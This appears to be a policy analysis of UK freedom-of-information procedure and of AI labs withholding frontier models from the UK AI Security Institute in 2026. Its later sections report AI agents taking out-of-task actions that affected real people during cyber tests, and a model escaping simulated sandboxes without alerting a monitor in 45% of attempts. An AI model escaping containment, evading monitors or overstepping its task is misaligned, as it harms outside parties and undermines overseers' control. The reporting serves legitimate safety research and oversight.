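The department also withheld material from the notes on these meetings because releasing it might damage relations with a country it did not name. Most of the leading labs are American, so officials could use the same argument to withhold an agreement with one of them. The argument would be most persuasive for results that the American institute had shared in confidence.

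That reply did not mention the confidence exemption, but a lab would probably want the government to use it. The exemption covers only information that the public body obtained from someone else. In a 2006 case about Ryanair's deal with an airport owned by Derry City Council, the Information Tribunal ruled that a negotiated contract was generally not information that one side had obtained from the other. By that reasoning, the terms a lab negotiated with AISI might fall outside the exemption, as with the American exemption for commercial information.

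The requester's best public interest argument is that Parliament cannot judge whether voluntary access is an adequate substitute for a law without knowing what the labs agreed to provide. In December 2023, when MPs asked why Britain had no AI bill planned, a minister cited the Bletchley testing agreement.

### "Not held", "refused" and "neither confirmed nor denied"

These answers mean different things, and news reports often blur them.

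A reply of "not held" means that the department searched and found no record. The event may never have happened, another body may have the file, or officials may have agreed something by telephone and written nothing down. DSIT's statement that it had undertaken no OpenAI trials is more informative because it gives the reason there would be no records.

A refusal usually confirms that the information exists. DSIT's *Response* (2025) to a request for ministers' ChatGPT histories states that the department held the material and was withholding it. If the Cabinet Office refused a request for Anthropic's access agreement in the same way, the public would learn that the agreement existed. A refusal on cost grounds may not confirm this, because the department may not have looked for the information. GOV.UK labels the culture department's reply "Fully withheld", although officials had not established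 whether they held the information.

A single reply can disclose some information and withhold the rest. In September 2024 someone asked about a conference that AISI was organising in San Francisco for companies that had accepted the Seoul commitments. DSIT's *Response* (2024) gave the criteria for invitations, said that AISI had not yet settled its budget for attending, and withheld the names of invitees as personal data. The requester had offered to accept the names of organisations instead, which would not normally be personal data, but DSIT described the organisations only in general terms.

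The published details also need checking. The page for DSIT's *FOI2025-00262* (2025), another request for ministers' chatbot records, lists the outcome as "Request refused". It dates the response 10 May 2025 but its publication 10 April, so at least one date must be wrong.

A public body may also refuse to confirm or deny that it holds information if doing either would cause the harm an exemption is meant to prevent. The exemptions for national security, international relations, confidence and commercial interests all allow this. The government could, for example, refuse to say whether AISI was testing a model that Meta had not announced. Such a refusal would be hard to justify for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, because the government has already confirmed early access to both.

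Narayan's refusal to give a running commentary has a similar effect, but it is not a formal response of this kind and cites no exemption. Such refusals protect a secret only if the government uses them consistently. If ministers confirm early access for some labs and stay silent about others, people will assume that the others gave none, which may be unfair to those labs.

### Challenging a refusal

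A requester who is unhappy with a reply can ask the department for an internal review, in which officials reconsider the decision. Under government guidance, this should take about 20 working days, or up to 40 in complicated cases. A review is most worthwhile when the department has withheld a whole document under an exemption without considering whether it could release part of it.

The next step is a complaint to the independent information regulator, which can read the disputed document and order the department to release it. Either side can then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can reconsider the facts as well as the law, and after that to the Upper Tribunal on points of law. The process is slow, and a lab may release several new models before it ends. The delay matters more for the results of a single test than for an access agreement, which may last for years.

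The government can also make a refusal harder to overturn. A minister may sign a certificate stating that national security requires an exemption, and the tribunal has only limited grounds for setting the certificate aside. In rare cases a cabinet minister can veto an order to disclose. The labs cannot veto a release, although a department would normally consult them before releasing their information.

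A parliamentarian who receives an unhelpful written answer cannot use any of these appeals. Under the Ministerial Code, ministers should be as open as possible with Parliament and withhold information only when disclosure would not be in the public interest, but no tribunal enforces the Code. The parliamentarian who asked about OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta in January 2026 could table the question again or submit it as a freedom of information request. If the department refused the request, it would at least have to identify the exemption it relied on and, in most cases, explain why that exemption applied.

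## Models withheld from the UK institute in September 2026

The disputes of 2024 and 2025 were between Britain and the labs, but in September 2026 the US government became involved. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and the Financial Times reported that AISI had not tested it first. Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. In October the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn the request. Neither government appears to have published the request, its withdrawal or any new terms, and much of this account therefore relies on newspapers and unnamed officials.

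| Date in 2026 | Event | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations | The company |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested | The company for the release, an unnamed Cabinet Office spokesperson for the test |
| By 9 September | News breaks that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release | The Financial Times, and later AISI's director by name |
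| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The companies |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | A senior US official and another person, both unnamed |
| 25 September | Bloomberg reports a British confirmation | An unnamed British official |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision | The newspaper |
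| 2 December | AISI publishes results from tests that included a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 | AISI |

### The missing test of Mythos 5.1

There is good evidence that AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. De Zoete appears to be the only named official in either country to have confirmed any part of the September story.

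Anthropic's launch announcement is weaker evidence. It said Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, calls the recipients "US vetting organisations", but the announcement described who could use the model, not who had tested it. Anthropic distributes the model through two programmes, one for security professionals and one for life scientists.

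Some of the coverage exaggerated how unusual this was. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times for the claim that no company had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch. But Politico reported in 2024 that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without a British test, and Google has said that it gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release. A safer claim is that this was the first known time Anthropic had withheld a major model since it began giving AISI unreleased models in June 2024.

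A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The spokesperson added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release, and that no country could tackle the risks alone. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) dates Astra's release to 3 September, so at least one American lab was still sharing an important model with Britain at the time. The spokesperson did not criticise Anthropic, and did not say whether AISI had asked for Mythos 5.1 or why it had not received it. Anthropic did not answer ITPro's questions before publication.

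AISI had also restricted its own testing at the time. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during a test. It resumed most of its evaluation work only in the week of 1 October, after tightening controls on internet access and adding live monitoring. AISI was therefore not running some of the tests most relevant to a cybersecurity model when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The pause is unlikely to explain Anthropic's decision, because during it AISI tested Astra, whose cyber capability OpenAI rates as "critical". But because of the pause, AISI lost less by missing Mythos 5.1 than it would have a few months earlier.

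### What the White House asked for

Politico reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cybersecurity policy for the White House. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, says Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the labs shared the models with partners. The British official's confirmation to Bloomberg makes the report somewhat more credible because the two governments had different interests in the story, but that official may have heard about the request second-hand.

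No company is known to have publicly confirmed that it received or followed the request. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Stan reports that Politico got no comment from Anthropic, Bloomberg got none from OpenAI, and the White House answered neither outlet.

Reports also disagree about how forceful the request was. Politico described officials asking the labs to wait, while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House had "ordered" them to stop sharing. If it was a request, the decision was still each lab's to make, and the lab is partly responsible for the result. But after the June export controls, Anthropic had reason to treat a request from Washington as more than a suggestion.

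It is also unclear when officials made the request. Butcher puts the order in September and says it prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Both can be true only if the order arrived by the day of the release. American pressure may have begun earlier. In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration had started deciding which organisations could use new frontier models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished version of the story. Anthropic's remark about working with the government on access also suggests that officials had some influence over the launch. None of this shows that officials had mentioned AISI by 1 September, and Anthropic may have decided on its own to withhold the model from the institute.

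There is even less evidence about the three models released on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats them as covered by the request and counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But Stan and Reuters, in their accounts of Politico's story, refer to new models in general, and Stan names only Mythos 5.1 as withheld. AISI might have tested one or more of the three before release, or never asked for them. Politico published its story two days after the launches, so the story cannot show what happened before them unless it names the models.

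### How the request ended

Everything known about the reversal seems to come from the Telegraph. Reuters attributed the news entirely to that newspaper and got no immediate response from representatives of President Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher, summarizing the Telegraph story, attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister. Butcher also writes that access to Google DeepMind's models resumed, although the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Perhaps the request went to more companies than Politico knew, or the Telegraph simply listed the three labs that usually work with AISI.

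Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days. That matches the time between the Politico report on 24 September and the Telegraph report on 11 October, but the request must have started before Politico heard of it, and the reversal may have happened some days before the Telegraph reported it. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which was released 40 days before the Telegraph's story. These reports also don't establish that AISI then received Mythos 5.1.

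According to Reuters, the reversal meant that American developers could give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The labs were again free to share their models but were not required to. It is unknown whether Washington attached conditions, such as finishing its own review first.

### "Every new frontier model"

The senior US official told Politico that the White House had made the request because the labs were American and because this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That appears inconsistent with the record of British testing. In June 2024 AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and then shared its results with the American institute. The two institutes tested the upgraded version together that autumn.

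Those tests took place under President Biden, so the official may have been referring only to the Trump administration. But a British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had used Mythos and Fable before their release. An evaluation AISI published in April found that the Mythos preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

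The two are consistent if the policy concerned the order of testing. American agencies could review a model first and still leave AISI time to test it before release. Astra may have gone through that process. On this reading, Mythos 5.1 was unusual because Anthropic released it before AISI could test it.

Alternatively, the policy may have been only a few months old. Trump's executive order of 2 June called for developers to give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access before selected partners could use a model. If officials counted AISI as one of those partners, the request would have followed from the order. This is difficult to check because CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had kept its framework for the scheme private.

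The official may also have exaggerated, since describing an awkward request to an ally as routine makes it sound less hostile. The most likely explanation is that officials had recently begun to prefer American review first, but applied that preference unevenly. The phrase "every new frontier model" is too sweeping to be reliable evidence of how the government treated any particular model.

### Whether a lab broke a promise

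Nothing public shows that Anthropic or OpenAI broke a promise to Britain in September 2026. Neither company's memorandum with the UK mentions unreleased models, and ministers did not name the companies when they told Parliament about commitments made at Bletchley. The summit's testing statement gives governments a role in evaluating models "developed within their countries", which in this case supports a role for the US more than for the UK.

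An unpublished access agreement could change this assessment. It might require Anthropic to provide each new model, or allow the company to withhold one if the US government objects. The labs' unpublished agreements with CAISI, the American testing centre, could also contain relevant terms.

If Anthropic had promised to supply Mythos 5.1, the American request would explain why it didn't, but would not cancel the promise, because a request is not a legal prohibition. Anthropic would have had to disappoint one of the two governments, and most companies in that position would understandably side with the one that could shut down their sales. But this means that British access depends on American consent, which is not how ministers described it after Bletchley.

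Google had made the firmest written promise of the three labs, to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. If Google had withheld a model at Washington's request, the case that it broke a promise would be stronger, but none of these reports identifies a Google model that AISI did not receive.

It is fairer to criticise the labs for their silence. Anthropic could have told the public that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1, and whether the US government had asked the company to wait, without helping attackers. It may have explained itself to AISI privately, but its customers and the British Parliament had to rely on the press.

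### Access after October

The first sign that Anthropic and AISI were still working together came on 23 October, when they published separate but coordinated reports about the agents that had misbehaved during AISI's cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 had taken actions outside its task that affected real people and organisations. AISI had carried out those tests before the September dispute, so they are not evidence that it had access to newer models.

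The December results are much better evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) attributes its findings to "our pre-deployment testing". AISI had a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards switched off, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. Anthropic had therefore given the institute early and generous access to the successor to the model it had withheld.

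One experiment shows what that access made possible. Researchers had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitoring program checked each model's actions but did not read its written reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to take part, which made up 64% of its total. A tester with only the filtered commercial product might have learned much less about what the model could do.

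Tests like these are most useful as a series. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that AISI has used its pre-deployment tests since May to track how easily people can monitor frontier models. They report that monitoring is getting harder, in some respects faster than they expected. For example, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. When a lab withholds a model, AISI loses a data point in the series as well as the chance to find faults in that model.

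AISI identified the newest model it tested only by a codename, DERWENT, and did not disclose which company made it. The model escaped undetected in 32% of the attempts it carried out. The codename may protect an unannounced product, and it suggests that AISI has more access than it can discuss. Without the company's name, readers can't use the result to check whether any particular lab is cooperating.

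AISI's results do not show whether American agencies examined Mythos 5.2 first. If they did, the policy the official described in September could still be in force, except that Britain now gets access before the release.

### A single exception or a lasting American priority

Soon after the Financial Times story, The Next Web wrote that the withholding of Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI before release. If it did not, and OpenAI also held models back, The Next Web said AISI would be losing the access its work depends on. The reports about the September request suggested that AISI was losing this access, but Mythos 5.2 now suggests that the withholding of Mythos 5.1 was an exception.

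Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, expected the problem to get worse, calling the episode "just the start of what is to come". McBride said it was "unserious" for Britain to build an AI strategy on AISI beyond the next two years. The reasoning is that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so it may see foreign institutes that depend on early access as an attempt to govern American technology. The reversal counts against the forecast in the short run, but two years have not passed.

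Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. The reported American explanation concerned the nationality of the companies and the security of American systems, with no mention of speech.

That explanation supports the view that Washington will keep putting its own review first, even if it usually lets Britain test as well. Nothing in the reports of the reversal suggests that officials rejected the reasoning behind the request, so they could make the same request about a future model, especially one that can find weaknesses in software. Giving American organisations such a model first would let them repair their systems before others could look for the same flaws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri similarly conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

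The Next Web reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but still did not have Mythos 5.1. That makes it less likely that Anthropic's decision came from a quarrel with AISI.

### Whether Britain should make access compulsory

Some observers took the September episode as proof that voluntary access does not work. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on labs to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee likewise found in its November report that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access.

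Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, the American centre. If AISI doesn't get access to a model, CAISI may not be able to make up for the lost testing.

The legislative proposals reported that autumn dealt mainly with other problems. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor and restrict systems that might lead to it. That could involve inspecting models, but Jones does not describe any power for AISI to demand a model before release. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support. Narayan planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting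 AI-related security breaches. As Butcher describes them, these would apply to companies that run critical national infrastructure and would not give AISI access to models.

A compulsory testing law might not have given the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1. The most obvious version would require a British test before a company offers a frontier model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the duty would not have applied. A broader law could require access to every frontier model, wherever it is sold, but Britain would struggle to enforce that against a company based in the United States. If the US government used export controls to forbid sharing, the company would face conflicting laws and might keep its models out of Britain altogether.

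A legal requirement would be more useful in ordinary cases, where a lab wants to sell in Britain but would rather skip the test or allow only a few days for it. Parliament could set a minimum testing period and require labs to remove their filters on request. The government could also cite the law instead of relying on goodwill when another country asked a lab to wait. The main drawback is that labs might give AISI only what the law required, and some of the institute's most useful work has depended on labs giving more.

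Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of independent AI testing firms and do more research on how to verify what AI systems do. These steps would not replace a test of the withheld model, because an outside firm would also need the lab's permission.

Parliament could also pass a narrower law requiring labs to notify AISI before they release a frontier model anywhere, and to say whether they will share it with the institute and, if not, why. Enforcing this against foreign companies would still be difficult, but a notice reveals much less than a model, so labs and the US government would have less reason to resist. In September 2026, AISI could have learned from such a notice whether Anthropic or the White House decided to withhold Mythos 5.1.
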